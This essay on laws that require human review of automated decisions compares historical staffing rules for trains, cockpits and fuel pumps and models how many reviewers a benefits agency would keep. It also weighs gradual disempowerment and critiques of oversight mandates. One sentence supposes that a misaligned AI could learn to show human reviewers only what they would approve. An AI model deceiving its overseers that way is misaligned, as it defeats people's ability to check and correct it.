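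Financial incentives for overseers have been disappointing so far. The Joint Research Centre paid its professionals according to results, and they still rejected advice that would have earned them more. This was probably partly because they never learned how their choices had turned out, which participants complained about in interviews. In their full report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving overseers data on their own performance and biases, and clearer guidance on when to override. A recruiter could then learn, for instance, that most of the candidates they had hired against the system's advice did badly in the job.

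Planted errors can provide such feedback where real outcomes take years to appear. Airports already project images of fake weapons onto luggage scans to test screeners and keep them alert. In follow-up experiments, Wolfe's group found that brief practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find more targets when these became rare again. This was largely because people became more willing to report a target, so false alarms can rise too. An employer who plants wrong decisions among real ones would also have to make sure the planted ones never reached a real driver or applicant.

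### How far the laboratory resembles legal review

In most of these experiments, the person and the software see the same information. The Joint Research Centre deliberately gave its models only the details that the professionals could also see. This makes the comparison clean, but it removes the main advantage a human reviewer can have, which is information the software lacks. Uber's one successful defence in Amsterdam concerned a driver whom its staff had interviewed, and the screeners in Allegheny County knew what the caller had said. A reviewer who can telephone the driver may do far better than the participants in these experiments. California's SB 947 lets a reviewer confirm a dismissal from the system's own data, so the experiments represent what that law requires fairly well, though they are a poor model of a proper investigation.

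Other differences between the experiments and real work make reviewers look better than they would on the job. Participants work for minutes or hours, usually with software that makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert. They have no backlog and no manager who wants the cases closed. In the recruitment experiment, experienced people put in less effort when the algorithm was good, and a reviewer who spends years approving nearly perfect output has far more opportunity to do the same.

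The experiments also require a question with a correct answer, such as how many sums an applicant solved. Many legal decisions have no answer that everyone accepts as correct, for example when a judge decides whether to release a single parent who has a high risk score.

A direct test of a mandate would randomly assign some cases to software alone and others to software with the required reviewer, then compare what happened to the people affected. Utah's acne pilot has most of what such a test needs, but it reduces the physicians' role in stages rather than at random. If later patients do better or worse than the first hundred, the state will not know whether the change in review caused the difference.

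## Earlier laws that kept workers on automated machines

Nobody seems to have run a randomised test of a requirement for human involvement, but some older staffing rules that lasted for decades are rough natural experiments in enforced augmentation. In the United States, contracts and laws kept firemen on locomotives that had no fire to tend, a third crew member in automated cockpits, and attendants at fuel pumps that drivers could operate themselves. Most of these were reserved-task rules, like the Illinois law on therapy.

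A staffing rule can keep people employed, keep them skilled, or keep them in control of the machine, and evidence that it did one of these does not show that it did the others. For example, a railroad can pay someone to sit in a locomotive without letting them drive it, and a skilled driver may still have to follow a computer's instructions.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

On a steam locomotive, the fireman kept the boiler hot while the engineer drove. Diesel locomotives made the fireman's work unnecessary, but from 1937, national agreements between the railroads and the firemen's union kept a fireman on most of them. Later contracts, including the Diesel Agreement of 1950, kept similar terms, according to a court opinion on Justia. Some states also had full-crew laws, which set a minimum crew for each train.

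The union argued that the fireman was a second lookout who could take over if the engineer fell ill. Railroads also used the job to train new engineers. The railroads called it featherbedding, meaning pay for work nobody needed. They were losing business to other forms of transport, and in November 1959 they gave notice that they wanted to eliminate the posts.

In 1962 a presidential commission urged the removal of 40,000 railroad firemen and other unneeded workers, according to Time's *An End to Featherbedding*. The union refused to negotiate on that basis, and by the summer of 1963 a national strike was close. Congress then imposed arbitration for the first time in peacetime. That November the arbitrators ruled that almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains were "not necessary", as Time reported. The Harvard Crimson (1963) put the cut at 90 per cent of the jobs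 and reported that both union representatives on the board dissented.

If each fireman cost the railroads roughly $6,000 a year, the median American family income at the time, 33,000 of them cost about $200 million a year. Nobody produced a good measure of the firemen's effect on safety. In 1968 the Supreme Court declined to strike down Arkansas's full-crew laws, which railroads had challenged, and left it to legislators to decide whether larger crews made trains safer.

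The posts disappeared slowly. Arbitration let railroads shrink their payrolls but protected workers who already had the jobs, according to SMART-TD's *Lac-Megantic adds voices on crew size issue*, a rail union's summary of a newspaper report. State laws also prevented some cuts. The D.C. Circuit's *Bhd. of Locomotive Firemen & Enginemen v. Bangor & Aroostook R.R* (1969) describes an earlier ruling on railroads that a full-crew law had prevented from cutting firemen while the arbitration award was in force. Under that ruling, if the state repealed its law only after the award had expired, the railroad could no longer use the award to dismiss them.

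Voters ended the state requirements in California in 1964 and in Washington in 1966. The national dispute outlasted the award and ended only in 1972, when the two sides agreed to reduce the posts as people retired or left. The rule had lasted 35 years, although most of the jobs were already disappearing after 1963.

### The two-person train crew

Train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two by the 1990s, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (11th Cir. 2026). The engineer drives, while the conductor leads the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. No federal regulation set a minimum crew size until 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the national rail safety regulator, required at least two people on most trains.

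The rule goes back to July 2013, when a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The FRA proposed a minimum crew in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. Another appeals court overturned the withdrawal, and the agency restarted the rulemaking. More than 98.5 per cent of the roughly 13,500 comments it received supported the rule.

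Smaller railroads can continue existing one-person operations if they notify the FRA and adopt certain safety measures. One of these is an alerter, which sounds an alarm and eventually stops the train if the engineer does not respond. The largest railroads need the agency's approval, and to get it they must show that a one-person crew would be "as safe or safer" than a two-person crew.

The agency still had no statistics showing that a second person prevents accidents. It relied on research into how crews share mental work, on the growing length of trains, on a rise of more than 40 per cent between 2013 and 2022 in the rate of accidents caused by human error, and on workers' accounts. A former engineer described how, when a small child did not react to the horn, the conductor saved the child by running out onto the nose of the locomotive to give a warning.

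The judges upheld the rule by two votes to one on 11 August 2026. The majority held that the FRA did not have to wait for many crashes before acting. Judge Branch, who dissented, objected that the agency had substantially the same data as in 2019. She also pointed out that Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

The majority's reasoning makes sense for rare, catastrophic accidents, but it would support a third crew member almost as well as a second. The outcome depended largely on who had the burden of proof. In 2019 the lack of data was a reason not to require a second person, but under the 2024 rule it counts against a large railroad that wants to remove one.

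The judges also disagreed about the rule's cost. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, which excludes the wages railroads could save by running trains with one person. The majority accepted this because a railroad can still save those wages if it shows that one person is safe enough. Branch thought the agency should have counted them. At $100,000 a year each, ten conductors would cost $1 million a year, more than the FRA's estimate for the whole industry in an average year. The estimate is therefore realistic only if railroads can get approval fairly easily or would have kept their conductors anyway.

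The rule has applied since June 2024. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Full Crew Railroad Regulation*, written by an opponent of the rule, predicts that the railroads will ask the full appeals court to rehear the case and then petition the Supreme Court.

A rule that binds every railroad can't protect railroads from competition with trucks. Railway Age's *Rail Labor Ordered to Negotiate Crew Size* argues that freight could move to trucking companies with cheaper drivers, and later to autonomous trucks. It also argues that Positive Train Control, an automatic braking system that cost the railroads more than $15 billion, makes one-person crews possible. The FRA replies that the system does not perform eight of the conductor's safety functions.

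### The third seat in the cockpit

Early jet airliners usually had a flight engineer as well as two pilots. The first Boeing 737s also flew with three people, partly because of Air Line Pilots Association policy, according to the union's *Aviation's Safeguard*. By 1981, all but two of the airlines that flew the 737 used a crew of two.

The union threatened a walkout after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, approved the DC-9-80 for two pilots in August 1980. An agreement averted the walkout in March 1981, and President Reagan appointed a task force of three experts to decide whether two people could fly the new jets safely.

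The union argued that a third person in the cockpit relieved overworked pilots, watched for other aircraft and could fill in if a pilot collapsed. Manufacturers and airlines replied that automation had removed much of the work, and that a third person with little to do could become bored and distract the others.

Each side had studies to support it. In a 1969 study of the 737 by United Air Lines and the union, the third crew member noticed significantly more traffic and more missed procedures than either pilot did. This is evidence that a third crew member helps, but not that having one prevents crashes. Boeing compared accident records and found that jets with two-person crews were safer than those with three. An author at Western Airlines classified the causes of accidents differently and found that jets with three-person crews were safer.

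McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, unanimously concluded that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". They found that aircraft with two-person crews had at least as good a safety record as those with three. Two-person crews flew 42 per cent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, when American airlines had no fatal accident in more than four million passenger flights. That record is reassuring about both kinds of crew, but it doesn't show which is safer.

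The task force accepted that pilots were often overloaded, but proposed reducing their distractions instead of adding another crew member. For example, cabin staff should deal with difficult passengers without calling the cockpit. It reached the same conclusion about three planned jets, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310. Flight engineers then gradually disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

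The report also gives a reason for caution about expert opinion, since pilots used to three-person crews tended to doubt that two were as safe, while those who flew with two tended to see no difference.

### One pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have since proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner during the cruise while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of this idea and flights with only one pilot from take-off to landing. The study concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two.

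The agency lists five main problems: detecting when the pilot is incapacitated, fatigue and drowsiness, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks between pilots, and physiological needs such as using the toilet. It now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology and test it with two pilots first. It will consider smaller crews only if the technology's safety benefits are proven. Transport unions are campaigning to keep two pilots on every flight, as ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* reports.

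Regulators can also restore a requirement after relaxing it. In September 2026 the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that let certain Cessna Citation business jets fly with one pilot. The change affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

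Requiring a second pilot does not guarantee that either pilot stays skilled. In 2014 the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a simulator with much of the automation switched off. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The law had required them to be in the cockpit, but the computer had been doing much of this mental work.

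### Attendants at the fuel pump

New Jersey banned self-service fuel in 1949 and Oregon followed in 1951. In New Jersey, station owners wanted the ban because a self-service competitor was undercutting their prices. Both states gave fire safety as a reason. Oregon's law also mentions the needs of older and disabled drivers, and unemployment among young people.

The safety argument has become much less convincing. Drivers in the rest of the country have pumped their own fuel for decades, and no other state has found the fires serious enough to require attendants again.

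The bans protected jobs. The economists Emek Basker, Lucia Foster and Shawn Klimek found that between 1977 and 1992 American self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump than comparable full-service ones. A 2005 report by the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, cited estimates that the bans cost drivers 2 to 5 cents a gallon, or $10 to $25 a year for someone who buys 500 gallons. These estimates are old, and attendants' wages have risen since. Drivers in New Jersey could easily overlook the extra cost, because the state's low fuel tax long kept its prices below those in neighbouring states.

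Oregon lifted its ban on self-service fuel in stages. It allowed self-service in rural counties first, and the state fire marshal suspended the ban during the pandemic and during a heatwave in 2021. In August 2023 the state legalised self-service everywhere, after station owners complained that they could not find enough staff. In the more populous counties, stations must still staff at least half of their pumps and charge the same price at all of them.

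The ban had lasted 72 years, about twice as long as the rule on firemen. A likely reason is that its cost was spread over millions of drivers who barely noticed it. A small number of railroads paid the firemen's wages, and they had the money and the motive to fight the rule for years.

### Jobs, skill and control

| Rule | Kept people employed | Kept them skilled | Kept them in control |
|---|---|---|---|
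| Firemen on diesels | Yes, until arbitration and retirements removed the posts | Partly, by training future engineers | Hardly, since the engineer drove |
| Two-person train crews | Probably, where railroads would otherwise cut the post | Plausibly, through practice with breakdowns | Partly, since the conductor leads the crew |
| Third cockpit crew member | Yes, at some airlines | Yes, but in work that new cockpits automated | Hardly, since the captain decided |
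| Two airline pilots | Yes | Only partly | Yes |
| Fuel attendants | Yes | There was little skill to preserve | No |

Pilots are the clearest case of workers whom the law requires and who also have real control. American regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, so a captain who thinks the weather is too dangerous can refuse to take off. But this power comes from that authority and from the airline's inability to fly without a captain. The rule on crew size adds a second person and does not by itself give anyone the power to refuse.

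The firemen's union also had considerable power because it could threaten a national strike, but this gave a fireman no more say over the train. Locomotives could run without firemen, so the union's power depended on contracts and the right to strike. Once Congress imposed arbitration, the union could not save most of the jobs. The pilots were in a stronger position in 1981 because airlines could not operate without them, yet their threat won them an inquiry but not the third seat.

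A worker can therefore have control over a machine without having bargaining power over the employer, or the reverse. The current laws on dismissals and medical decisions mostly regulate the reviewer's task, and contain little about whether the employer could manage without the reviewer.

### Machines that did part of the job

Each of these machines took over a different share of the work. A diesel engine eliminated the fireman's main task but could not drive the train. An autopilot can fly most of a route, but pilots still make decisions and handle emergencies. At a self-service pump, the customer rather than the machine does the attendant's work.

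The safety case for a second pilot or conductor is mostly that a person working alone may fall asleep, collapse or make a mistake that nobody notices. Four of the five problems in EASA's study concern the remaining pilot's body. An aircraft that needed no pilot would avoid these four but would have others, such as software faults and cyberattacks. The study therefore supports keeping two pilots as long as the aircraft needs one, but it is weak evidence about a machine that can do the whole job.

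The fireman is a better guide to that situation, because the new engine removed his original task completely. His defenders had to find other reasons to keep him, such as watching the track, and the rule survived for decades after its first purpose had gone. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that the law can keep people in work that machines can do. But the firemen had a large union, and the railroads still could not run without other human workers. If AI could also replace the engineer, the dispatcher and the manager, few people would be able to stop the trains by refusing to work.

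Staffing rules for trains and aircraft are also easier to enforce than a duty to review software's decisions. An inspector can count the people in a cockpit, but could not tell from the number of recruiters at a company whether any of them had read an application.

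## Whether mandated involvement could slow gradual disempowerment

Staffing rules have kept people in jobs for decades after machines took over their work, but most of those people had little say over the machines. Anyone who hopes that requiring human involvement will preserve human influence over the economy, culture and the state therefore has to explain how the required person would exercise that influence.

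### What Kulveit and colleagues propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest that governments require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy in particular fields. Governments could also restrict AI's ownership of assets and its participation in markets. A progressive tax on AI-generated revenue would fund payments to the public and subsidise human participation in important sectors. The tax could support the oversight mandate, for example by paying part of the salaries of radiologists whom a hospital is required to keep.

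Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve "mostly as stopgaps", though possibly important ones on the way to something more robust. They argue that each limit gives up some of the value AI could produce, and the more it gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt the limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They also emphasise that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

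A mandate can be worth having even as a stopgap if it preserves real human influence for long enough. How much it preserves depends heavily on how much work it leaves for people to do.

### Twenty-one reviewers or 625

Suppose a benefits agency employs 1,000 caseworkers who make 10,000 decisions a day. Each caseworker makes ten, which allows 48 minutes per case in an eight-hour day. The agency then buys software that can decide every case, and the law requires a person to review the results. Reviewing *N* decisions a day at *t* minutes each takes *Nt*/480 reviewers. In the table, 2,000 of the 10,000 decisions are refusals, and 5 per cent of the people refused ask for a review.

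| What people do | Decisions they look at each day | Minutes on each | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide every case themselves | 10,000 | 48 | 1,000 |
| Review every decision thoroughly | 10,000 | 30 | 625 |
| Review every refusal thoroughly | 2,000 | 30 | 125 |
| Glance at every decision | 10,000 | 1 | 21 |
| Review refusals on request | 100 | 30 | 7 |

The agency could claim human involvement with either 625 reviewers or 21, but only the longer review, which needs 625, keeps much of the workforce. A European regulator might well reject a one-minute review as a token gesture, but none of the laws described so far sets a minimum time.

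If a reviewer costs €50,000 a year, 625 reviewers cost about €31 million a year and 21 cost about €1 million. Each minute the agency cuts from the average review saves it about €1 million a year. A manager could cut the average from 30 minutes to 29, and then to 28, without making any decision that looked like abandoning human oversight.

Software also lowers the cost of making more decisions. The agency might start to reassess people every few months and triple its caseload to 30,000 decisions a day. It would need 1,875 reviewers to review them all thoroughly, almost twice its original staff. A mandate with a realistic review time therefore limits how often the agency can use its power over claimants.

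The legal scholar Aziz Huq recognises this effect in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He points out that relying on machines alone makes each use of a state power cheaper, and that a human decision adds friction. His example is armed drones, where keeping a person in the process might prevent a rapid growth in killings. Whether friction is desirable depends on what it slows down. In the benefits agency, it would reduce needless reassessments but also keep new claimants waiting for money.

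### Refusing a bad decision

A reviewer with a veto can correct the software's mistakes or refuse to carry out a policy. As the software improves, correcting its mistakes becomes a weaker reason to keep the reviewer, and people often miss the mistakes that remain. In a study Bauer cites, 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with its help.

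The power to refuse a policy matters more to the argument about disempowerment, and it matters even when the software makes no mistakes. Suppose a minister secretly orders the agency to reject claims from a district that voted for the opposition. Before the agency used software, dozens of caseworkers would have had to carry out the order, and some would probably have objected, delayed or told a journalist. With software, the minister may need only one obedient engineer to change a setting.

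The 21 reviewers might not notice, because each refusal would come with a plausible reason, and a reviewer who spends a minute on it could not tell that the reason was false. The 625 reviewers would have a much better chance. They would have time to read the files, would repeatedly find that a file did not support the refusal, and could compare what they found.

Officials can misuse this discretion too. Registrars in the American South used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting until Congress suspended the tests across much of the region in 1965. Software that applied the law evenly would have treated those citizens better. The veto helps the public only when officials are more inclined than their superiors to treat people properly, or when abuse requires so many officials to cooperate that it is hard to organise. The second condition requires many officials, but it is more dependable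 because they don't have to be unusually virtuous.

Reviewers will rarely refuse if they expect to lose their jobs for it. The Platform Work Directive's ban on punishing overseers for doing their work therefore matters more here than a rule about training. A law for public agencies could go further and let reviewers report an unlawful pattern directly to a court or parliament.

### Bargaining power

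Workers have influence if an organisation suffers when they stop working. If no decision can legally take effect until a person approves it, a strike by the 21 reviewers would block all 10,000 decisions. Each reviewer would seem to have far more bargaining power than any of the 1,000 caseworkers had.

But the agency could replace them within days, since almost any manager can glance at a file for a minute. American air traffic controllers were far more skilled, but the government dismissed more than 11,000 of them in August 1981 for striking illegally. It kept much of the traffic moving with supervisors, military controllers and controllers who had not joined the strike while it trained replacements. The 625 thorough reviewers would be harder to replace, especially if the law required qualifications that take years to obtain.

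A legal requirement also creates a weaker kind of dependence on people than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. A government funded by income tax depends on its citizens' work. If it instead taxes AI companies and uses the money to employ caseworkers it doesn't need, the caseworkers depend on the government. Several Gulf monarchies employ most of their working citizens in government jobs funded largely by oil and gas, and those citizens have little power over their rulers.

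Mandates on private employers do slightly better, because they preserve wages that the state can tax but does not pay. But when a law creates the need for workers, the government can remove that need by changing the law. Workers have bargaining power while the law lasts, but that power can't be the main thing that protects the law.

### Knowing how the institution works

If caseworkers only approve the software's results, the agency may eventually have nobody who could decide a claim without it. This loss of skill may begin earlier if people won't train for jobs they think will disappear. A mandate could counteract this, because a student might still train as a caseworker if they expect the law to require caseworkers for the next thirty years. But the EU's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI gives students little reason to expect such laws to last.

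The agency could keep this knowledge fairly cheaply by having staff decide 5 per cent of cases without seeing the software's answer. That would be 500 cases a day, which would take 50 caseworkers at 48 minutes per case. The agency could also compare the software's decisions with theirs, which would be a check that the 21 reviewers' approvals could not provide.

If the software failed, those 50 people could handle only one case in twenty. They would know enough to train others, but there would be too few of them to run the agency. Given the Polish colonoscopy results, the agency would also have to test whether part-time practice kept them skilled. Because it might not, it would be safer for some of them to work without the software permanently.

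People outside the agency also need to understand its automated decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems or their outputs to be easy to understand, so that people can still navigate law, science and official procedures. Otherwise, a claimant who wanted to challenge a refusal might need another AI system to explain the benefit rules, and neither the claimant nor the reviewer could check the explanation.

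### Buying time

A mandate that only slows automation could still help if people use the time to notice and correct problems. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the problems may be hard to see. In one of their scenarios, the economy grows quickly and people stay rich by today's standards but lose influence over economic decisions. A government run largely by AI might likewise have less corruption and better services while its citizens' influence declined.

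"Gradual Disempowerment" recommends that governments measure human influence directly, for example by tracking the share of large companies' major decisions that AI makes and AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. Laws that require human involvement could supply some of this information. If a benefits agency had to publish how many minutes people spent on each type of decision, the public could see that time fall from 30 minutes to one while there was still time to object.

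The time available depends partly on how quickly organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast it transforms society. Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. On this view, the agency might take many years to rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff even if the software were ready tomorrow.

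If so, the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe may take a long time to push out organisations that keep human oversight. Mandates would also look more practical, because they would reinforce delays that already exist. But slow change can have the same result as fast change, as it would if the agency replaced its caseworkers over fifteen years instead of three. The argument is better evidence about how much time people have to act than about what happens if they don't.

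Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also think institutions need serious reform, so they would be unlikely to welcome a law that froze the agency's procedures.

Delay can also harm the people it is meant to help. Huq describes how, in 2018, Flint, Michigan, responded to pressure from residents by abandoning a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and returning to human judgment, which found them far less often. The decision gave residents more say, but some of them probably waited longer for safe pipes.

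Crick (2026), a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, warns in *Human rights in the loop* that organisations can also come to treat human hesitation as a defect to design away. For example, a manager who measures reviewers by the number of files they close will see a reviewer who stops to telephone a claimant as a problem.

### Decisions that existing laws leave alone

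Most of the laws described so far protect an individual who wants a loan, a job, medical treatment or access to an app, but the argument about disempowerment concerns whole economies, cultures and states. AI can choose which companies an investment fund finances, which diseases a drug company studies, or which songs a streaming service commissions and plays to millions of people. None of these decisions would normally trigger Article 22 of the GDPR, because they aren't decisions about a particular person.

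The AI Act goes somewhat further by covering safety systems in critical infrastructure and certain uses in courts and elections. But it excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. This leaves out posts held by soldiers and intelligence officers, who are among the people whose refusal would matter most if a government turned against its citizens.

Some older laws require human involvement in other parts of the economy. Every British company must have at least one human director, American copyright protects only works with a human author, and Britain and the United States grant patents only for inventions with a human inventor. These laws give businesses a reason to keep someone involved, but that person's contribution can be small. For example, a director can sign software-drafted resolutions without reading them.

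The proposed restrictions on AI ownership and market participation would affect investment and production more directly. A government could also require a responsible person to approve decisions above a certain size, such as closing a factory or lending more than €10 million, but it could hardly require approval for every stock trade or song recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people can closely oversee AI's work in the economy, because it will happen too fast and on too large a scale.

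Which gaps to fill first depends on what causes the danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical reply to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the most convincing versions of their scenario depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among a few humans. If the danger is a small group in control of obedient AI, the most valuable mandates would keep people in the police, the army and the tax office, where they can stop abuses of power by refusing orders. A rule about CV-screening software would help much less. If the danger is misaligned AI, human reviewers might detect it, but a capable system could learn to show them only what they would approve.

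### Oversight as an excuse

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight legitimise flawed systems, create a false sense of security, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Such rules may therefore be worse than none for slowing gradual disempowerment. The public might notice if an agency replaced all 1,000 of its caseworkers, but might be reassured if it kept 21 and announced that a human approved every decision.

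Green proposes a different procedure for government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any planned human oversight would work. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. The algorithm used in Poland's job centres would probably have failed the first step, because the ministry had no statistical analysis of what help unemployed people needed. According to Crick, a British parliamentary committee recommended a similar requirement of prior approval for high-risk AI systems in September 2026, and also recommended an independent oversight body.

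Institutional review can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, and it gives the public a say over whether to automate, which a reviewer inside the agency doesn't have. But it doesn't replace the reviewer, because once the agency has approval, the software can keep running without anyone's continued agreement. Kulveit and colleagues expect formal controls such as public consultations to become less effective when a government needs its citizens less, and Green's procedure is one of these controls. Institutional review and human reviewers work better together, with approval depending on how many reviewers the agency will keep and what they can refuse to do.

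The required human may also take the blame for a system they couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* applies the idea to the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The system had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the family, and prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

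The driver's conduct was hard to defend, but Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a machine that rarely fails, which people are bad at. Htin adds that social workers who use predictive software can be blamed for ignoring the data if they override it and a child is hurt, or for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

Blame also affects whether reviewers use their power. A manager can trace an override to the caseworker who made it, while a caseworker who approves the software's result can blame the software. Approval is therefore safer for the caseworker, even if both choices are equally likely to be wrong. A mandate meant to preserve human influence would have to reverse this, for example by making the agency liable for harm and protecting reviewers who gave reasons for disagreeing. Htin proposes making organisations liable if they deploy a system without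 designing the human's job properly or training people to handle the system's failures.

### Huq's doubts about a right to a human decision

Huq considers whether a right to a human decision could rest on accuracy, on the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, on flaws in how machines reason about individuals, or on wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these justifies a general right. People can be inaccurate and opaque too, and a machine can take individual evidence into account if its designers supply it. He would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

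Huq agrees that machine learning could give governments and large companies too much power over everyone else, because they have the data and the computers. But he thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to believe that scattered individuals could correct this by each demanding a human decision. He compares this right with decades of procedural rights for criminal defendants, which the state has often worked around, and with privacy rules based on consent, under which people give up their data for small immediate rewards.

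This is a strong objection to review on request, which would employ only seven people in the benefits agency. It is weaker against a duty to keep 625 reviewers, because that duty applies whether or not any claimant complains. Huq accepts that human decisions can help spread authority through the state and let officials second-guess those above them. He considers this useful, but something other institutions could also provide. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, courts and elections would weaken along with the civil service, so a society should not count on one of them to replace another.

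Huq also relied on technical limits to keep machines out of some work. In 2020 he saw no reason to think machine learning could handle decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future. AI systems now routinely write moral and legal arguments, so that barrier is much weaker. People who want humans to make such decisions will increasingly have to defend that choice on other grounds.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, is even more critical of the right in Article 22 of the GDPR and concludes that it has failed on all counts. He wants to protect human agency instead by involving people before, after and above the loop. In the benefits agency, claimants and staff might help write the software's rules before it runs, and a public board might have the power to withdraw it. A few dozen people with power over the rules could influence more decisions than hundreds of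 reviewers who see one file at a time. But a government could also more easily appoint, persuade or replace the smaller group, which is a reason to have reviewers as well.

### Competition and the Manchester Compact

A mandate is easiest to sustain where review costs little compared with what is at stake. If the agency makes 2.5 million decisions a year, 625 reviewers add €12.50 to the cost of each. A bank could add that to a €20,000 loan without losing many customers, but a delivery app could not add it to each €5 delivery.

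Public agencies also face less competition than companies do. A benefits office, court or police force does not lose the people it serves to a cheaper one abroad. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states compete with each other too, but this argument is most convincing for armies and the economy as a whole. Paying for careful caseworkers would barely affect a country's military position. The objection about competition is therefore weakest for some of the public posts where the power to refuse is most valuable.

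The argument from competition is much stronger for private production. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who argue in a study of states that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". A country that required human designers in its factories could lose business to one that did not.

Countries could make human involvement a condition of market access. The GDPR and the AI Act already apply to foreign companies that offer services in the EU, so a lender can't avoid European rules by moving its computers abroad. This works when the decision concerns a local customer, but works badly for a washing machine that AI designed, ordered and tested in a foreign factory. The EU charges importers for the carbon emitted in making certain goods, and could in theory charge for missing human involvement too. But while an inspector can estimate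 a factory's emissions from its fuel use, there is no comparable way to measure whether people really decided how to run it.

Another answer is for countries to agree on common rules. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and hopes to use the position to agree a Manchester Compact. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026).

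Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Waiting avoids binding British companies to rules that their rivals escape, but it may leave Britain without an AI law if the talks fail. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the effort needs both the United States and China. The leading AI companies are based in those two countries.

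The compact may also protect a different kind of control, because it focuses on people's ability to direct the most advanced AI systems. A reliable stop switch might provide that ability, but the benefits agency could have such a switch and still employ 21 reviewers. G20 declarations are not legally binding either, so a compact would matter mainly as a first step towards rules with inspections and penalties.

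### When the government wants to repeal the mandate

A mandate also depends on continued support from a government that may need its citizens less over time. The government could repeal the mandate, postpone it or define meaningful involvement so loosely that a one-minute review qualifies. Colorado's legislature replaced the state's right to human review before that right took effect, even though the state still needed its citizens as much as before.

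Repeal could also be popular. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq, suggests that people who now prefer human decisions may eventually call for governments to use AI instead. If software paid benefits in a day and caseworkers took a month, many claimants would vote to remove the caseworkers. Each claimant would benefit immediately, while the loss of influence would be spread across the population and might not show for years.

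A constitution could protect a good mandate from a passing government by requiring a large majority to repeal it. That would also make a bad mandate hard to correct, and a government that no longer needed its citizens might ignore the constitution anyway. A large group of people with a reason to defend the law is a more common protection. The firemen on diesel locomotives kept their jobs for decades because they had a strong union. A workforce of 625 can organise, lobby and explain to the public what would be lost, while seven reviewers would hardly be noticed.

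Timing therefore matters, because a legislature that acts while the agency still has 1,000 caseworkers can preserve a workforce that will help to defend the mandate. If it waits until 21 are left, the agency would have to recruit and train hundreds of people, at high cost and against the wishes of a government that had managed without them.

### Mandates with a real job in them

A law could replace vague demands for meaningful involvement with requirements that an inspector can check, such as limits on workload. California already requires hospitals to have at least one nurse for every five patients on general medical and surgical wards. If the benefits agency had to allow 30 minutes for each review, nobody could review more than 16 cases in an eight-hour day.

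| Requirement | What an inspector could check | How the agency could still evade it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 16 cases a day for each reviewer | Case logs and payroll | Leave files open without reading them |
| Evidence from outside the software, such as a call to the claimant | Notes and recordings | Make short calls and ignore the answers |
| Planted errors among real cases | The share that reviewers catch | Plant obvious errors or warn the reviewers |
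| Some cases decided without the software | Whether the human decision came first | Choose only the simplest cases |

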